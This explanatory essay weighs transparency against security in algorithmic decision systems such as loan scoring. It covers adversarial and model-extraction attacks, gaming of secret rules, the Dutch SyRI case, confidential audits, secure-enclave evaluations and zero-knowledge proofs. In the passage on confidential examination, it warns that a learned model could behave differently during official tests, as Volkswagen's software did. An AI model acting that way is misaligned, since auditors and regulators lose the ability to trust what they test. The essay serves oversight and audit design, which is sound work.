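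In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested whether knowing that a developer has done this helps an attacker. They ran nine attacks against image classifiers, using 181 models in all, on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (very small pictures) and ImageNet (larger ones).

Attackers did best when they prepared their attacks on a model of the same kind as the target, defended or undefended. Against undefended targets, preparing on an undefended model rather than the best of the defended models raised the error rate by an average of 49.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 25.1 on ImageNet. Against defended targets, preparing on a defended model instead of an undefended one raised the error rate by much less, an average of at least 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet.

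This gives a developer some reason to keep attackers guessing. Fenaux and colleagues calculated how much secrecy is worth by treating the choices as a game. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that models misclassified under one of the stronger attacks. (Without any attack, the shares were 24.2% for undefended models and 28.3% for defended ones.)

| Attacker prepares on | Undefended target | Defended target |
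|---|---|---|
| An undefended model | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| A defended model | 34.8% | 36.4% |

A developer that openly defends its model should expect an error rate of 36.4%, since the attacker will prepare on a defended model. If the developer hides its choice and uses an undefended model 21.5% of the time, the attacker can cause an error rate of at most 36.1%, whether it prepares on a defended or an undefended model. Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by about a third of a percentage point, and only if the developer sometimes leaves its model undefended, which few developers would accept.

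The other results were similar. Disclosure made no difference in seven of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, and weakened the defence by at most 1.04 points in the other 11. When the attacker could also pick the best attack, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and weakened the defence by 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues correctly conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but in their results, defending a model mattered far more than whether the developer disclosed the defence. They suggest, but did not test, that developers might gain more by secretly combining several different defences.

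The finding covers only one fact about a model. Fenaux and colleagues note that attacks become more effective as attackers learn more about the model, which is also why Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to see a model's internals.

### What explanations give away

Some explanations make it easier to rebuild a working copy of a model from its answers, which is called model extraction. A competitor could use a copy of a lender's model to avoid the cost of developing one. An attacker could use it to plan attacks, and an applicant could use it to test as many changes to her application as she liked.

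The loan formula contains four unknown numbers: the starting 40 and the weights 5, −8 and 6. Someone who sees only scores needs four suitably different applications to find them all, because each score gives one equation linking them. Someone who also sees a gradient explanation needs only one score, because for this formula the explanation is a list of the three weights. The refused applicant's score is enough to work out the starting number, since 47 − (5 × 3) + (8 × 1) = 40.

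Three fewer applications make little difference, but explanations save an attacker more queries when the model is larger. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one of them, a copy of an image-recognition network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels. Counterfactual explanations also help attackers, because each one shows a point just across the line between acceptance and refusal. Another study used them to build a copy that agreed with the original in about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries.

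Withholding explanations does not necessarily protect a model. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the components of an existing attack that used LIME and SHAP explanations to copy models of tabular data. Across six datasets and five types of model, knowing which features an explanation ranked highest gave no consistent advantage over choosing features at random. By default, LIME also sorts quantities such as income into ranges, and using the range boundaries in its output improved the copy's agreement with the original model by up to 41 percentage points. But those boundaries depend on the background data, not the model, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them independently. An attack that requested no explanations beat the original attack by 7.0 points on models with continuous features.

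Magara and colleagues limit this conclusion to the default settings of LIME and SHAP, and to attackers who have similar data, know the type of model and can see its probabilities. Gradients and counterfactuals may well reveal more. An attacker can work out a simple scorecard's formula from the scores alone, though, so a lender that withholds explanations to protect the formula mostly inconveniences its applicants.

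Explanations can also expose people. Someone who knows the loan formula and the average applicant can work out all of the refused applicant's data from her Shapley values. Income contributed −5, and the formula gives 5 × (income − 4), with income in units of €10,000, so her income must be €30,000. The −4 for missed payments means she missed one, and the −3 for the device means she used a phone. She might have shown her explanation to a friend or posted it online to ask for advice. Oksuz and colleagues therefore advise treating such reports as sensitive data, because limiting the number of queries doesn't protect a report that has already leaked.

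Other attacks try to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, for example, learning that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Researchers have inferred membership from statistics about an explanation, and from how far a person's case lies from the nearest counterfactual. Oksuz and colleagues found that no type of explanation is always unsafe and that no defence always works. They also point out that many of the studies changed other parts of the attack when they added explanations, so the results do not isolate how much the explanations leaked.

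### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. Only the key should have to stay secret, since users can easily replace it. Security engineers still design systems on the assumption that attackers know everything except the key.

Hardt and colleagues similarly write that keeping a decision rule secret is "not a robust solution", because information can leak and outsiders can often learn about the rule from its results. Ghalme and colleagues mention that volunteers in Germany donated data to help reconstruct SCHUFA's secret credit score. According to research cited by Cofone and Strandburg, Uber drivers formed online groups to game the company's system, and Uber kept updating the system to close loopholes.

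The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because a loan formula has no key to replace if it leaks. A lender that secretly favors applicants who use desktop computers cannot quickly switch to another secret rule that predicts repayment equally well. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore supports designing rules that still work once published, but it does not show that publishing every rule is harmless. If a lender checks applicants' incomes with their employers, it can tell everyone that income counts, and lying will still be difficult.

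Random checks are the closest equivalent to the secret key in an encryption system whose method is public. A tax office can announce that it audits one return in fifty at random without helping anyone evade tax, because nobody can tell from the announcement which returns it will choose.

### Who benefits from the secret?

Officials in New York City have kept the details of their school admissions lottery from parents, partly on the grounds that parents would game it. Cofone and Strandburg use this as a typical example and argue that nobody should accept such claims at face value. They describe secrecy as a principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal but has different interests and can hide its actions. Here the principal is the public, and the agents are the officials and companies that decide who gets a school place, a job or a loan.

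An agency that spent too little on its model, or built a biased one, can't give that as its reason for keeping the model secret, but it can say that people would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg think a model's quality helps in judging how seriously to take this claim.

A model that rarely makes mistakes is usually hard to game, because it tends to measure something closely tied to what it is meant to predict. For example, a charity might want employees who care about community service. If it requires five years of volunteering for ten hours a week, hardly anyone will fake that to get the job. A single ten-hour stint would be easy to fake, but it would be a poor requirement even if nobody faked it, since people volunteer for a day for all sorts of reasons. Some accurate predictors are still easy to game. A gang's secret meeting place identifies its members very accurately, but once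 they learn that the police are watching it, they can meet elsewhere.

At the other extreme, gaming can do little to make a model that is usually wrong less accurate. Cofone and Strandburg cite PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would occur, and give its false alarm rates as 99.4–99.9%, depending on the crime. They think a trade-off is most clearly needed for models of middling quality, and concede that a secret, gameable rule is sometimes the best society can do. They also argue that an institution that tolerates many undeserved acceptances, but objects to disclosure because gaming might cause more of them, probably has another reason for objecting.

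Cofone and Strandburg do not measure how often claims about gaming are pretexts, and their argument about poor models goes too far. A model can be wrong about most of the people it flags and still find fraud at twice the rate of random checks, an advantage that gaming could remove. It is also debatable whether a private lender acts on the public's behalf, though they fairly answer that the law forbids lenders to discriminate. The argument about incentives does not depend on this. In the desktop example, the lender loses money on the ten defaults, while most of the harm from refusals falls on the 90 people who would have repaid. An institution in that position will tend to see more gaming, and less correction, than an impartial observer would.

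### The Dutch fraud system SyRI

In 2020 a Dutch court considered such a claim in a case about SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a legal instrument for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. According to Dutch News' *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020), officials at the social affairs ministry devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it to list people suspected of housing or social security fraud. It linked records from different government organisations and drew up risk profiles based on people the authorities had already caught.

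A coalition of campaigners sued the state over SyRI, and the two sides disagreed about what the system was. In the Asser Institute's *Curtailing the surveillance state*, an interview from before the ruling, the ministry maintains that SyRI only compared a very limited set of data, while the coalition maintains that it mined a very large set to profile people. Seeing the model would have helped to settle this, but the state kept it secret from both the coalition and the court. The state argued that people could adjust their behaviour if they knew the indicators (The Hague District Court, 2020).

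The court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It found that the state's interest in fighting fraud did not justify the intrusion into people's privacy, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*. The court also saw a risk that SyRI would "inadvertently make connections based on bias", as quoted in EPIC's *Dutch Court Rules Secret Welfare Algorithm Violates Human Rights* (2020). It ordered the government to stop using the system.

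The state's claim about gaming had some basis. If one indicator had been unusually low water use at an address where someone claimed to live, a fraudster who knew this could have left a tap running. That would be a reason to hide the indicator from people who claim benefits, but not from the judges or any independent experts they might have appointed. By withholding the model from them too, the state prevented anyone from checking whether its indicators met the four conditions for gaming, or whether they predicted fraud at all.

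The case supports Cofone and Strandburg on that point, but it does not prove their suspicion about motives. Outsiders could not establish whether SyRI was a good model that needed protection or a bad one that benefited from it. Rotterdam's welfare model was close to random guessing, so its secrecy had protected almost nothing of value. The SyRI ruling concerned the balance struck by one law and did not require governments to publish every fraud model. It left open what they could disclose and to whom.

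### Faults that outsiders cannot see

Secrecy can also make a system less resilient when circumstances change. Suppose that phones become the normal way to apply for a loan and phone users begin to repay as reliably as desktop users, but the lender still deducts the equivalent of six points from them. It refuses those near the pass mark and so never sees them repay, which leaves little sign in its records that the deduction is out of date. An outsider who knew about the deduction could ask whether it still made sense. If it is secret, only someone inside the company can ask, and they may have no reason to.

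Fenaux and colleagues used open models to find a fault of this type. Earlier evaluations used only attacks prepared on undefended models, which made defended models look safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the strongest such attack raised a defended model's error rate by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the strongest attack prepared on another defended model raised it by 17.2. The researchers could discover this because other developers had published dozens of defended models. Attackers could have used the same models and would have had no reason to report what they found.

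A hidden fault does more damage when many institutions share it. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of the people who would repay, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all three refuse an applicant who would repay is then one in a thousand. If they buy the same score and use the same pass mark, the chance is one in ten, and applying to more lenders that do the same won't help.

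Real models fall somewhere between these cases, because lenders train them on similar data. The image experiments suggest how similar separate models' weaknesses can be. Attacks prepared on one set of undefended models caused other undefended models to misclassify an average of 77% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, up from 6%. Those pictures were designed to cause errors, so ordinary mistakes may coincide less often. Still, buying from different suppliers does not guarantee independent judgements.

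Lenders share scores for reasons other than secrecy, and publishing a good model could lead more of them to copy it. But when everyone can see a shared model, any user or competitor can find a fault and warn the rest. If the supplier keeps the model secret, each lender sees only its own results and may assume that the others have checked it. Similarly, if a credit bureau wrongly recorded that an applicant had missed a payment, ten lenders using that record could refuse her, and she could reasonably conclude that each had looked at her case and found her a bad risk.

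## How can a system be examined without exposing it?

The invented lender has a reason to hide its desktop term from applicants, who could exploit it. It has no such reason to hide the term from a regulator, or to hide its error rates from anyone. Cofone and Strandburg therefore argue for differentiated disclosure, giving different audiences different information about the same system. Whoever writes the rules has to decide what an institution must disclose, when, to whom and on what legal grounds.

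### What each audience needs

A person the system has refused needs the data it used and the reasons for the result so that she can check whether it was right about her. The wider public needs to know how often the system is wrong and whom its mistakes affect. Competitors could use the details of a model to build a better one or to copy it, and copying might discourage investment in new models. Regulators, courts and auditors need to see enough of the model, code and data to test what the institution tells everyone else.

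Cofone and Strandburg think institutions can publish a good deal at little risk, including approval and error rates for different groups, the sources of the training data, the people it covers, what the developers trained the model to predict and how they tested it. General descriptions are also safe to publish but much less useful. For example, an employer can say that its hiring system respects fairness without revealing that the training data favoured one group.

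For the lender, the division might look like this:

| Information | Who could have it |
|---|---|
| Approval and error rates by group, source of the past loans, the fact that the model predicts default | Everyone |
| The fact that income and missed payments count | Everyone |
| The applicant's own recorded features | The applicant |
| The device term and all the weights | Regulators, courts and auditors |

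Publishing the weights for income and missed payments too would do little to help applicants cheat, since both are hard to fake. But it would reveal that something else affects the score, because a desktop user who calculated her own would find six points she could not account for. EU law also entitles a refused applicant to know which of her data the lender's automated decision used, and she can tell anyone she likes. The lender could perhaps keep the size of the device term confidential, but not its existence.

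Cofone and Strandburg are more sceptical of trade secrecy than of gaming as a reason to withhold information about a system. Trade secrecy is meant to let innovators recover their investment, but when a city commissions a model, the contract price already covers the work, and a model that performs badly contains little worth protecting. They accept that the maker of a very accurate commercial model has a better case for secrecy, though not for unlimited secrecy.

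### Error rates that call for an explanation

Published error rates can also show outsiders where to look further. Cofone and Strandburg propose that institutions publish an error profile that shows, for each group, how often the system wrongly refuses people and how often it wrongly accepts them. A single overall rate can hide large differences between groups. A model that is wrong about 10% of people overall might be wrong about 3% of one group and 35% of another.

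If both types of error are rare in every group, the profile gives little reason to suspect the design. If both are common, the institution should have to justify using the system at all, though a rough rule may be acceptable as a cheap first screen before a careful review. Between these extremes, if errors are mainly of one type or differ between groups, the institution should have to disclose more unless it can give a good reason for the pattern.

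Suppose the lender estimates its errors, partly from a random sample of loans to people it would normally refuse. It reports these results for every 1,000 applicants in each age group:

| | Aged 40 or over | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 730 | 600 |
| Of these, wrongly refused | 40 (5.5%) | 80 (13.3%) |
| Would default | 270 | 400 |
| Of these, wrongly accepted | 60 (22.2%) | 20 (5.0%) |
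| Total errors | 100 | 100 |

The formula is wrong about 10% of each group, but its mistakes tend to favour older applicants and harm younger ones. Among applicants who would repay, younger people are more than twice as likely to be refused as older people, and the lender now has to explain why.

The lender might say that a default costs far more than a lost customer. That would justify a cautious formula, but it doesn't explain why the lender is so much less cautious with older people, because the cost is the same at any age. A better answer is that younger applicants default more often. Even with an unbiased score, a lender tends to refuse more of the good borrowers in a group with lower repayment rates, because more of that group fall below the pass mark. Cofone and Strandburg call differences between groups "highly suggestive" of a problem, which is too strong when the groups differ in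 repayment rates. But the presumption only requires the lender to answer, and the lender may have to support its answer with further evidence.

That evidence could come in phases. The lender might first give an auditor its formula and records in confidence. She would rescore the applicants without the desktop term and find that the approval gap narrowed sharply, so the younger borrowers' repayment rates could not fully explain it. A regulator could then order wider disclosure or make the lender change the formula. If the term is going to be removed, there is little reason to keep it secret to prevent gaming.

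It can be acceptable for a system to make one kind of error more often than another. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free to protect innocent people from conviction, and wrongly denying food aid to a hungry family is worse than wrongly granting it to a family that could manage without it. The acceptable balance depends on the decision, and Cofone and Strandburg don't want institutions to set it alone.

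However, many institutions do not know their error rates. Cofone and Strandburg reply that an institution unable to estimate how often a consequential system is wrong has failed a minimum standard, and that regulators might ban the system until the institution can. Approval rates by group are available in the meantime. This is reasonable for a large lender. But an institution that calculates its own profile can choose a flattering method, so it should have to publish the method, and someone else should be able to repeat the calculation.

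### Confidential examination by a court or regulator

The oldest method is to show the system to someone who must keep it secret. In American litigation, a protective order can allow only the other side's lawyers and experts to see the system. A judge can also examine the material alone (in-camera review). Outside court, an institution can open its system to a government agency, or to auditors who sign a confidentiality agreement. The Dutch state could have defended SyRI this way.

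An examiner of this sort can ask follow-up questions and demand records, and so investigate problems that no one anticipated. The method needs no new technology, but it does need people who understand both the model and the field where it is used. The examiner must also trust the institution to hand over the system it actually uses. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software made cars behave differently during official tests, and warn that a learned model could do the same.

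Government examiners now do some of this work on language models. When Anthropic considered Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only examiner outside the United States with access to it, according to the think tank CEPA. Within a week, AISI had published a warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. This shows that a confidential examination can produce public findings quickly. But developers can refuse such access, and AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

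### Running tests inside a sealed computer

Sometimes the examiner also needs to keep her test questions secret. If a developer sees them, they may end up in the training data, and later scores will mean little. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. Until recently, either the developer had to hand over its model or the examiner had to hand over her questions.

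A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's operator cannot read. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end. It also calculates a fingerprint of the software inside, a number that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs it with a secret key derived from numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip. Before sending any data, the examiner checks that the fingerprint matches the software she agreed to. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that she also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in its signed report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

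In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, the developer and the examiner first check the enclave. The developer then uploads its model, and the examiner uploads her questions. Each side reviews the code the other wants to run. Either side can hide part of its code if software confirms that the hidden part uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

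Google announced the first double-blind test of a leading proprietary model in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare it to an exam in which the student has not seen the questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had processed before, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute that used only public material, so neither side risked exposing anything confidential.

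Computing overhead is a minor obstacle. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5% and say that legal agreements and code review take far more effort. Trust is a harder problem, because the security depends on the chip's maker and the cloud company not colluding against the user. In this pilot the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and ran the service that verified the enclave's reports. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary and could not be inspected or limited to approved functions, a gap that AVERI knew about and accepted. The pilot therefore protected AVERI better than sending its prompts to Google in the ordinary way would have, but AVERI still depended on Google.

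Enclaves can also give examiners access to a model's internals. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial in which Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, recorded the internal activity of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. The enclave added about a third to the running time, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use. Most of this overhead arose because the recording tool made the processors exchange many more instructions, all of which the enclave had to encrypt. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for the company that supplied the platform, but they explain the overhead in detail and think better software could reduce it.

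An examiner who copies out enough of a model's internal activity might be able to rebuild parts of the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* therefore proposes a controlled exit to limit what leaves the enclave. The enclave also needs to be examined. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 problems in one large deployment, eight of which could have let attackers bypass its privacy guarantees. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluation methods, which may lead to voluntary standards.

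### Proving which model made the decision

A lender could pass an audit with one formula and use another on its customers. Cryptography offers a way to detect this without revealing either formula. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains the method using the example of an insurer that wants to keep its model for deciding claims secret.

The company first publishes a commitment, a string of characters calculated from the model and a random number. The string reveals nothing about the model, but the company cannot later pretend that it came from a different one. An auditor then certifies the committed model. For each decision, the company supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the recipient that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the notation of Scaramuzza and colleagues, the company proves that it knows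 a secret w for which:

C(x, w) = y

For the refused applicant, x is her recorded features, w is the lender's secret weights, y is her score of 47 and C is the calculation. The proof also shows that w is the model behind the published commitment. She could check the proof without learning the weight of the device term.

Such a proof guarantees that the calculation was right, but not that its inputs were true. If the bank has wrongly recorded a missed payment, the lender can still prove that the certified formula gives the applicant 47. The proof also doesn't show that the formula is acceptable, so she still relies on the auditor's judgement. Luck and colleagues add that a certificate of accuracy covers only the cases used in the test, so auditors need cases that the company had not seen when it committed to its model.

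The applicant no longer has to trust a chip maker or a cloud company, but she does have to trust the proof software. For a short scorecard, the calculation is so small that cost should hardly matter. For language models, it is still the main obstacle:

| Source | What producing a proof costs |
|---|---|
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) | An earlier system took 388 seconds for one run of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023 |
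| *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) | About 57 tokens a minute for a model with 0.27 billion parameters, on ordinary processors |
| *Sable* (2026) | 41–50 times as long as running the model |

Proving a 300-token refusal letter would take more than five minutes at 57 tokens a minute, a rate measured on a tiny model. Checking a proof is much faster, and took 2.4 seconds for the Llama proof. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied sold such proofs, and rated the technique "Requires R&D" for leading models.

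Companies can save money by proving fewer of a system's answers. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe one approach, which records a fingerprint of every answer but proves only a random sample. If a proof costs 50 times as much as an answer, proving one answer in a hundred would raise the total cost by half. A sample would probably expose a lender that switched models for everyone, but it would probably miss one that switched for a single applicant. That applicant would need a proof on demand, and Scaramuzza and colleagues consider audits on demand the setting where full proofs are worth their cost.

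Researchers are also trying to prove how a company trained its model. *ZKBoost* (2026) does this without revealing the model or its data. It works on XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system that proves a decision tree was trained under fairness constraints. According to the survey, training is substantially harder to prove than a single decision because it involves a long series of steps that are often partly random.

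### Who checks the examiners?

The main objection to all these methods is that the public must trust examiners it cannot check. Someone who reads that a regulator found the lender's formula acceptable cannot repeat the examination. The regulator may be incompetent or too close to the industry, and an auditor may want to be hired again. Cofone and Strandburg concede that intermediaries can have their own interests, and write that there are "no perfect solutions to this dilemma."

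They reply that institutions can choose intermediaries to suit the case. A government agency is better placed to examine a private lender than to examine another part of the government. Auditors can examine either, provided someone monitors who funds them. A union or campaign group could examine a hiring system on its members' behalf, perhaps with a legal duty of loyalty to them. Other fields face similar problems, but examining a learned model is unusual in requiring expertise in both data science and the subject of the decision.

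Technology can reduce how much people have to take on trust. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing fingerprints of the model and the audit code so that users can confirm they are using the model the auditor tested. If the enclave's software is public and always produces the same fingerprint, anyone can rebuild it and compare fingerprints, and one honest person who finds a mismatch can expose a substitution. Google's pilot did not fully meet this condition because outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of its operating system.

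None of this shows that the auditor asked the right questions. Several independent examiners would help, and CEPA reports that governments do not want to rely on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. Published error rates also help, because a regulator that approved the lender's formula would have to explain the figures for younger applicants. The objection is a good reason not to let confidential examination replace public disclosure, but not a good reason to reject it where the alternative is to trust the company alone.

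### Designs with less to hide

Developers can ease the conflict by limiting what each answer reveals. If the lender gave exact scores, someone could work out its formula from four suitable applications. If the lender reported only "below 50" or "50 or above", they would need many more. The lender could also limit the number of test cases per applicant while letting an auditor run as many as she needs. This would slow down a single applicant, but a hundred applicants could still pool their results.

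Each protection covers only part of the problem. Differential privacy adds calculated noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. This can protect the people in the training data, but it does not keep a lender's rule secret. Slightly distorting the explanations may do little to prevent copying. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, simple distortions changed the accuracy of copied image models by at most 0.65 percentage points. Withholding explanations may also fail, because an attacker can sometimes derive them from the model's ordinary answers.

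A more lasting solution is to use features that are hard to fake. If an institution claims that its accurate rule is easy to game, Cofone and Strandburg would make it explain why it can't design an equally good rule that isn't. If the lender suspects that its desktop term stands in for savings, it could ask about savings directly. A bank balance on one day is easy to inflate with a loan from a friend, but an average balance over a year is much harder to inflate, and someone who raises it has probably become a safer borrower. The lender would have to pay to verify the balances, and applicants would have to reveal more about themselves.

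It could also simply drop the term. The shorter formula was nearly as accurate, and the lender could print it on the application form.
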